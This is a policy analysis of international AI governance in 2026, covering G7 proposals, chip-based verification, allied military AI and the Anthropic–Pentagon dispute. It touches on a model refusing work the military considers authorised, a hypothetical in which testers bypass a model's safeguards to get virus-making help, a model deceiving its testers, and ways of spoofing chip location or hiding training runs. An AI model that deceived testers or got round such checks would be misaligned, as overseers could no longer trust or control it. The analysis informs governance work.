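The heads of the three leading laboratories called for more international cooperation when they met G7 leaders at Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026. According to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and help governments cooperate. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured a standards body. In a closed session, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic reportedly called for a US-led coalition to shape global rules. Amodei's version included structured access to frontier models, chip restrictions that excluded China, and cooperation on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence.

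These ideas differ mainly in who would belong. Altman's forum could in principle include China, since he wanted standards that the whole world accepted, while Amodei's coalition would begin without China. A standards body could serve either, but someone else would have to enforce its standards.

The governments promised much less. They agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). They also asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates financial authorities' work on cybersecurity, to improve information sharing "as appropriate". Bitter considers the digital commitments substantial.

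Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) gives a more critical account. It says the leaders did not address the need for stronger public guardrails on AI development, and that France kept broad digital regulation off the agenda because Washington would not accept it. The two accounts are compatible, since common assessment methods would help governments compare models, but the leaders did not decide what to do about a model that performed badly.

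### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed a way to give such rules some force. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace and asks members for three commitments:

1. **Safety regulation.** Each member would hold its frontier developers to common standards, aimed only at risks of global catastrophe. Models without dangerous capabilities would remain a matter for national law.
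2. **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gained most from AI would help the others, for example with subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. Poorer countries would have a large say in what they received.
3. **Nonproliferation.** Members would stop outsiders from obtaining high-risk AI, through joint controls on chips and cloud computing and better protection against the theft of models.

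The commitments support one another. Regulation is a burden, so members receive shared benefits in return for accepting it. Non-member countries could undermine the rules by attracting developers with looser regulation, so members deny those countries chips.

Members would negotiate the standards, a central organisation would issue them, and each member would write them into its own laws. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would also review one another, much as countries already do to fight money laundering. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

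That threat works only if expulsion is likely enough and costly enough. Suppose ignoring the rules would save a country $2 billion and losing its chip supply would cost it $20 billion. Cheating pays unless the chance of detection and expulsion is at least 10 per cent. The threat might deter a country that imports all its chips, but it would not deter the United States, which controls most of the supply and is unlikely to cut itself off. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could together threaten to withhold what American companies need, but the first two rely on American troops or weapons for their defence. Chips for Peace could therefore bind the smaller members much more tightly than the United States, which has most of the frontier developers.

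O'Keefe acknowledges other problems with the plan. A country might take its share of chips and models and then leave. Governments may be lenient with companies they regard as national champions, and regulating their own military projects would be even harder. AI chips also have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so cutting off a country's supply would hurt its hospitals and businesses as well as a reckless laboratory. If China built its own advanced chips, the plan would be much weaker without China as a member.

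Parts of the plan already exist separately. The United States controls chips and, since November 2026, much rented computing power. Its licences set conditions on resale, security and users' identities, but not on how buyers test their models. Adding a safety condition would be legally awkward because allies could object that a US export office was regulating their AI industries.

### Can access to chips enforce safety rules?

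Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Location is the easier part. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Delaying the response only makes the chip look farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check chips around the world for less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness is the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the real chip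 anywhere.

Measuring a chip's work is harder. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and someone could tamper with them. According to estimates that Ansari quotes, secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in January 2027, they would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. China may have better chip factories of its own by then.

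Until then, a data centre could keep accounts of its chip-hours and let inspectors check them, for example by repeating some of the declared work. The accounts would have to be nearly complete. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical 16-bit speed. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so it could hide such a run by leaving 8 per cent of them unaccounted for. A centre with 100,000 H100s would need to leave only 0.8 per cent unaccounted for.

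Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic could narrow the search for secret training runs. Such software has achieved 95 per cent accuracy, but that was in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. If it mislabelled 5 per cent of jobs, and 10 of every 1,000 jobs were secret training runs, it would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

Physical inspections are already possible. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. The difficulty is political, because companies and governments would have to admit foreigners to some of their most sensitive buildings.

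Even perfect chip tracking would provide only part of the information a safety regime needs. A chip's location and workload can help show that a large training run took place, but not whether the resulting model helps terrorists, whether its safeguards work or whether its developer ignored a bad test result.

Cutting off chips is also a slow punishment, because an expelled country would keep those it had. With 10,000 H100s, it could finish another training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A remote off-switch would act faster, but the hardware is years away and few governments would buy chips that another country could disable. Chip access is therefore a poor way to stop one dangerous model, though it is a plausible way to persuade countries to join an agreement and accept inspections.

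### From a failed test to a response

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and gives it to the American and British institutes a month before release. The British testers get past its safeguards in three days, and the model then helps a novice with several steps in making a dangerous virus. The American testers use a different set-up and conclude that the model helps little more than an internet search would.

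The model exceeds every threshold in the table, so coverage is not a problem. The conflicting results cause the first delay. The network's guide does not cover safeguards or the help a model gives attackers, and no document sets a limit on that help. The two institutes could repeat each other's tests in a week or two if Washington still let the British use the model.

If the British agreed that the danger was real, they would want to warn the other members. Their best evidence would be a method for defeating the safeguards, which they would hesitate to send to eight other governments. A vague warning would be safer to share, but those governments could ignore it more easily.

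The process would probably stall when someone had to act. Britain could ask the company to wait but could not order it to. California's law requires reports of serious incidents, and a failed test before release probably isn't one. The European Commission could restrict the model in the EU, but the company could still sell it elsewhere. Washington could send another export-control letter, but export controls apply to foreigners, so an American who wanted to make a virus could still use the model. Everyone would be waiting for Washington, whose own testers had first found little wrong. The allies could not threaten the company's chip supply without confronting Washington.

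In South Korea, the same company would be easier to pressure because the United States could threaten to withhold future chips. But the company could still release the model it had already trained, and no government could recall the weights once they were published.

Suppose instead that the American company agreed to fix the safeguards. The institutes would test the model again, and someone would have to check that customers received the version that passed. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the tested version and the customers' version in a protected part of the chip that can prove which code and weights it is using. Today's chips might not withstand tampering by a determined government, but the method could give useful assurance about a company.

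Governments could remove much of the delay by agreeing in advance on a default, such as a 30-day wait whenever two institutes disagree about a serious danger. American developers would have to accept that a foreign institute could delay a release, and a rival outside the agreement would gain 30 days on them.

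## What would shared military use of AI require?

Armed forces that want to use AI together need compatible data, secure computers, permission to exchange models, common tests, an agreement on who may order an attack, and enough equipment. Mutual defence is one goal of the coalition Amodei proposes, whose members would share intelligence gathered by AI and produce drones. NATO and smaller groups have worked on the technical requirements for several years, but their members still disagree about how much autonomy a weapon may have. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department had a dispute over whether a supplier may limit how soldiers use its model.

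### The practical requirements

Two countries' drones may photograph the same vehicle and still produce data that can't be combined. Their clocks may differ, and a three-second error would misplace a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour by 50 metres, which could put it on the wrong street. Or one country may use a single label for ambulances and troop carriers. NATO has long had standards for exchanging such data, including Link 16, a radio network on which allied aircraft and ships share what they detect. AI makes this harder because a model trained on one camera's images often does worse on another's. Allies therefore need to share training examples as well as file formats.

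Secret work needs isolated networks, secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Anthropic obtained its Top Secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before use. Anthropic then cannot change the model or see what users ask it, and each new version must be tested again. An ally that wanted the same model on its own secret network would need its own chips, cleared staff and testers.

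Governments must also permit the transfer of a model. They may classify a model trained on secret images as highly as the images themselves, because someone with the model might learn what the images showed. In intelligence sharing, a country that receives secret material usually needs the supplier's consent to pass it on. If five countries contributed data to one model, each could block its transfer to a sixth. American arms-export rules are another obstacle, although the United States exempted Australia and Britain from many of them in September 2024.

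Common testing is harder for armies than for the civilian institutes, which already struggle to get matching results. A model that recognises tanks in Finnish snow may fail in a Philippine forest, so allies would have to agree on the terrain, weather and enemy deception to test against. They would also need a common limit on errors.

International law holds people responsible for attacks, whatever software they use, but human approval can involve very different levels of scrutiny. Suppose an AI system proposes 600 targets a day and ten officers each work a 12-hour shift reviewing them. Each target gets 12 minutes of one officer's attention. If the system proposes 6,000, each gets 72 seconds. A human approves every strike in both cases, so allies need to agree on how much time and information that person must have.

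Finally, allies need large numbers of drones and other equipment. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, or roughly 5,500 a day. An ally that used drones at that rate would exhaust a stock of 100,000 in 18 days. If allies used the same batteries, radios and explosive fittings, they could resupply one another. Many small motors need rare-earth magnets, so drone production depends on the same Chinese refineries as parts of the chip industry.

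### What allies do now

| Arrangement | Members | Purpose | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven Smart System | NATO's joint military command, which serves 32 countries | Combine battlefield data and help officers plan operations and choose targets | Price undisclosed | Bought in 2025, six months after NATO set out its needs |
| AUKUS advanced-technology work, or Pillar II | Australia, the UK and the US | Develop and share AI, undersea systems and other technology | No published joint budget | Joint trials since 2023, and easier arms exports since 2024 |
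| Five Eyes | The AUKUS countries, Canada and New Zealand | Share intelligence | Mostly secret national budgets | Decades of shared intelligence, and joint advice on securing AI |

NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. It has six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The strategy also calls for compatible systems and common testing, but leaves each member to apply the principles to its own forces.

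NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Its announcement emphasised the speed of the purchase and gave no figures for the system's accuracy. The software gives the joint command a common picture of the battlefield, but it doesn't make the weapons or approval procedures of NATO's 32 member countries compatible. NATO's technology agency also signed a contract with Google Cloud in November 2025 for isolated computing at its analysis and training centre.

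AUKUS provides better evidence that allies can exchange military AI. In a British trial in April 2023, Australian, British and American drones and ground vehicles worked as one group to find and track military targets. The teams retrained models during flight and moved them between the countries' systems. The three countries have also worked on common software for their P-8 patrol aircraft, which search for submarines by dropping floating sound sensors. But a large coalition at war would have far more problems than three unusually close partners had on a test range.

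Intelligence sharing depends on political consent, even when the technology works. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Ukraine is not a member of Five Eyes, but the suspension showed how quickly a country at war can lose information it relies on. Companies now also have their own arrangements with allies, and OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

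### International rules on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration is not binding and does not prohibit any weapon.

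The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Support has fallen, especially among the largest powers:

| Summit | Governments endorsing the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

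Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among the signatories in 2026. The United States refused to sign, even though the statement was non-binding and many of its closest allies accepted it.

Members of a UN weapons treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. They decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding rule. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on these weapons, with the United States and Russia both voting against it.

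### Where national policies differ

| Country | Policy on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| United States | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some of them |
| United Kingdom | Requires "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| France | Rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partial autonomy under human command |
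| Germany | Rejects lethal weapons outside human control and supports international limits on others |
| Japan | Does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons |

Under a Pentagon directive revised in 2023, an officer could exercise judgment by choosing an area, a type of target and a time limit before launching a drone, without having to approve each target. Another government might require someone to confirm each target, yet both could describe their policy as human control.

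Allies also disagree about which targets are lawful. American military doctrine accepts attacks on some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. Many allies require a target to contribute more directly to military action. A shared model could therefore identify an oil terminal correctly and still recommend an attack that one ally considers unlawful.

Allies have fought together under different weapons rules before. Britain, France and Germany have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, while the United States has not. The treaty allows members to join operations with non-members, but they may not use the weapons themselves or ask for them when the choice of weapon is theirs. This is a useful precedent for AI, although finding out how much of a decision came from software is harder than identifying a cluster bomb.

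### The two limits in Anthropic's contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic that July. The company's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits on Pentagon systems.

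In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be vital for national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but it had not accepted. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle and argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a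 warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed account of anyone's life.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it simply wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who should have the final say. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position on the grounds that a military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for exceptions to the limits. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack could not wait for a company's approval. But he was describing one negotiating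 meeting, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

OpenAI's principles of July 2026 set comparable limits on paper, ruling out the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. But contract language that OpenAI published earlier in the year applied the weapons limit only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Such a limit can change when government policy does, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed in place.

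### What the military reportedly did with Claude

US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* attributes this to Al Jazeera. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

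These accounts do not establish what Claude did in either operation or whether it helped choose targets. The military has confirmed using advanced AI tools against Iran and says humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and the court record shows no attempt to stop it.

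### The "supply chain risk" designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide Claude without usage limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a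 contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or other manipulation, even without malice |
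| View of the motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | A response to failed contract talks |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that officials were working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

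The Washington judges focused on Anthropic's ability to shape Claude before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

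Both courts' technical points can be correct. Anthropic cannot alter a model already running on a military network, but its training affects what the next version will refuse to do. Testing before deployment could reveal many of these refusals. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record to explain why its own tests would be inadequate, which is a major weakness in the Pentagon's case.

### Where the dispute stands

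The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials were about to finish moving classified AI work to other suppliers. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war or supply chain work. He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits described in the California ruling.

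On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the same court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

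The designation can affect allied companies too. A foreign supplier working on a US government contract may have to identify where it uses Claude and stop using Claude for that work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A European manufacturer could therefore have to keep Claude out of its American defence work even if its own government had chosen Claude for the same task.

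### Who decides how an ally may use a model?

| Who decides | Source of power | Problem for an ally |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Contracts, training and the choice of whom to serve | Its limits may not match the ally's laws |
| The company's home government | Export controls and purchasing rules | It can cut off access or favour its own forces |
| The state using the model | National law and military command | It may lack a substitute if the supplier withdraws |

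In practice, the state using a model, the company that makes it and the company's home government all have some power. A state with its own copy can decide how to use it from day to day, but still needs the company for new versions. The company needs its home government's permission to export them. The order that led Anthropic to shut down its newest models in June 2026 showed that this permission can be withdrawn completely.

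Company limits may also protect allies less than they seem to. Anthropic's surveillance limit covered Americans, and Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A British or Japanese citizen would have to rely on laws and agreements for protection from American surveillance.

Elected governments have a stronger claim than companies to decide how their armed forces fight. But a company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for work it considers unsafe, as long as customers know the limits before they depend on the product. Allies could require suppliers to disclose every military restriction, guarantee continued use of installed models and give notice before ending support. The supplier's home government would have to make a similar promise, since a company cannot waive export controls.

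Amodei has proposed that autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislatures and senior officers, perhaps by giving a court or legal panel an "off switch". In a coalition, the allies would have to decide whose court had that power. They may also disagree about whether a particular war is justified. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* describes the capture of Maduro as a kidnapping. A government that shared this view might refuse to let its data or models support a similar operation.

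### Two allies in one operation

Suppose two countries are defending a coast together. Country A lets a drone attack approved types of target within a defined area, while Country B requires an officer to approve each target. B's aircraft spots a vehicle, and a shared American model identifies it as a missile launcher with 90 per cent confidence. A's drone can strike in 40 seconds. B's officer needs two minutes to check, but the launcher could fire and leave in 90 seconds. Jamming then cuts the drone's radio link.

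If the drone attacks, B will have supplied information for a strike that its own rules would not allow. If it waits, the launcher may hit soldiers from both countries. In past coalition air campaigns, a country could appoint a "red card holder", an officer with the power to withdraw its forces from a strike. That works when planning takes hours, but not when the decision takes 40 seconds. The two governments would have to settle at least the following before the drone took off:

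| Decision | A possible agreement |
|---|---|
| Whose rules apply? | A's rules govern A's drones, but B's stricter rules apply when a strike depends on B's data |
| What happens if the link fails? | The drone returns unless both countries have approved independent attacks in that area |
| How sure must the model be? | Both countries set a limit after testing the same version on local terrain |
| Who can stop an attack? | Either country can withdraw its data or weapons, while A's commander controls A's drone |
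| Who investigates a mistake? | Both keep secure records and give cleared investigators access |
| What if the supplier withdraws the model? | Both keep an older version, or one from another supplier, that they have tested and may legally use |

Under this agreement the drone would return, because the attack depended on B's data and nobody had approved independent strikes there. The launcher might escape and kill people on the allied side, so B's participation would make A less effective militarily. A could reduce this problem by using its own aircraft to find targets. B could also approve automatic fire against incoming missiles while still requiring an officer's approval for attacks on vehicles. Many armed forces already accept automatic fire against missiles because people cannot react quickly enough.

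If the model's confidence figure is accurate, about ten of every hundred vehicles it identifies as missile launchers at 90 per cent confidence will be something else, and some could be fuel trucks or buses. Country A's commander might accept that error rate in an evacuated military zone, while country B's might reject it near a town. The agreement would therefore need to set different limits for different places and give someone from each country the authority to change them as civilians moved.

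## Would such an alliance reduce the dangers of an AI race or increase them?

Supporters of an alliance expect a secure lead over China to give democracies time to make AI safe, while critics expect China to respond by racing harder. Both could be right, because chip controls can slow a rival and also make it more hostile. The effect on safety depends on which change is larger.

### The case for a secure lead

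A race between evenly matched countries leaves little time for caution. If a laboratory finds that its new model deceives its testers, taking three months to fix it could lose its country the lead, but a laboratory two years ahead of its nearest rival would have time for the repairs. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he still worried about a race, especially between equally matched countries, and saw no conflict between that worry and his support for export controls.

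Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises a report by the Institute for Progress, argues that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage risks and give Washington more leverage in international talks.

The other half of the case for an alliance is that if advanced AI brought decisive military power, the first country to build it could impose its will on the rest. An autocracy that no longer needed people to enforce its orders might also never fall. Democracies might misuse the same power, but their voters and courts would have some chance of correcting the mistake. On this view, even someone who distrusts today's democratic governments should prefer that democracies lead.

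### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works properly.

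A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get a payoff of about s − Δ. If it let the leader win, it would get s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to cut corners as long as:

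s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, capped at 1. A larger margin makes the leader more careful, and more enmity makes it less careful.

The table applies this to an alliance that raises the leader's margin from 0.2 to 0.3. The inputs are invented.

| | Margin (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
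| Alliance, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Alliance, enmity up by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Alliance, enmity doubled | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The alliance makes the race safer only if it increases the margin by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Nobody has measured either for the United States and China, so the model can't settle the dispute, but it shows what the two sides disagree about.

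The number of teams also affects the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the overall chance of disaster in the model is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. Merging allied projects could therefore reduce the danger.

More surprisingly, teams knowing less about capabilities could also reduce the danger. In the same race between two teams, the chance of disaster falls to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if neither knows even that. A team that doesn't know a rival is close has less reason to take risks to beat it. This complicates safety agreements, which usually require countries to reveal their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

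### Where real states differ from the model

In the model, the race ends when one competitor wins. Real laboratories release new AI systems every few months, and a country that comes second can still use its AI. The model also excludes the possibility that a careless runner-up could cause a disaster after a careful leader had won.

It also assumes that capability is a matter of luck and that enmity is fixed and equal on both sides. Governments use export controls to try to lower a rival's capability, and the rival may resent them. Its teams agree on how dangerous each shortcut is, but real governments disagree, and one that considers the risk small will cut corners however large its lead.

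The most serious problem for the alliance is that companies within the same country also race each other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier. If so, each is the other's closest competitor. Keeping chips from China could add a year to America's national lead without giving either company more of a lead over the other. Democracies would also need to restrain competition among their own companies for a lead over China to make those companies more careful.

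### Can anyone control what the winner builds?

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark argues that whoever won the race would lose control of the AI they had built. He expects that the alliance would scale up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would neglect safety. In his view, researchers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, than to knowing how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race", unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner at least ends up better off than the loser.

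He proposes that governments encourage "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and forbid AGI until its developers can prove it safe. He wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, whose chance of failing in any given hour must be below 0.0001 per cent. The United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines, and could then press other countries to follow.

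Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster isn't fixed and depends heavily on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold back dangerous ones. This is a fair answer to fatalism, but it doesn't show that anyone will learn to control much more capable systems in time.

Tegmark's argument is also much stronger against racing than against withholding chips. If nobody can control AGI, democracies shouldn't hurry to build it, but they would still have a reason to stop others from doing so. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* takes roughly this position. It supports export controls but objects to Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing and his commitment to racing. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, so regulators would have to work out which systems qualify, and no accepted test can give them a numerical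 guarantee that any of them does.

### Does denial look like preparation for attack?

A security dilemma arises when one country takes steps to protect itself, another sees them as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Current Affairs accuses Amodei of ignoring this problem and compares his entente to the alliances of 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war. It also faults his reasoning about China, arguing that repression at home doesn't make a country dangerous to its neighbours and that the United States has been far more aggressive abroad than China this century.

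China's leaders could reasonably feel threatened by the entente, because Amodei's original plan openly aimed to achieve military superiority and isolate adversaries until they gave up competing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that expected to become permanently inferior might steal models, seize Taiwan or attack data centres while it still could.

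Supporters of the alliance can reply that China was already seeking self-sufficiency in chips and building up its armed forces before the controls began, so American restraint might not change either policy. A peaceful government could also become less peaceful once it had a decisive advantage, although that is equally true of the American government.

The alliance's design could ease the dilemma. Cyberdefences, vaccines and better security for models protect the allies without threatening China. Controls with published limits, such as exemptions for chips used by hospitals and ordinary businesses, would also be less alarming than an open-ended effort to keep China behind. But advanced chips have both civilian and military uses, so Beijing can't easily tell a defensive restriction from an offensive one.

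### Rules without rivals

Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, doubts that a club of democracies can manage risks that reach everyone. A virus designed with AI would spread through member and non-member countries alike. Effective rules need verification, so inspectors must have access wherever the danger is, including in rival countries. The rules also need legitimacy, which comes partly from letting the countries they bind help write them. Ryan points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system included rivals as well as friends.

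He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI. Countries most exposed to biological and cyber threats would have a central role in setting the standards. A body whose membership is wider than any one coalition's would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

The usual reply is that broad negotiations are slow and often fail. Ryan himself cites the talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed after a decade of work when the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start designing verification early. A small coalition could help by testing inspection methods on its own members first. Amodei's plan also allows for eventual universal membership. But China would probably be less willing to join a finished system than one it had helped design, so the coalition would need to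 leave some important rules open.

### Power inside democracies

An alliance could prevent a foreign dictatorship from dominating the world and still damage democracy at home. Governments in a race have reasons to keep AI projects secret, merge them and exempt them from ordinary oversight. A president with reliable AI agents might need fewer officials, soldiers and police officers, who can now refuse unlawful orders. AI could also concentrate power in companies. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI has named excessive concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI.

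The Decoder notes that Amodei's June essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI tyranny. He would address this by making safeguards against repression a condition of membership. Having several members could help, since the others could object if one began using AI against its own citizens. However, the allies would find it as hard to discipline the United States over repression as over safety rules.

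In the race model, fewer teams may mean fewer shortcuts, but a single merged project would give whoever controlled it enormous power. Several projects under common rules would spread that power, though the rules would have to be strong enough to keep the projects from racing one another.

### Deterrence by sabotage

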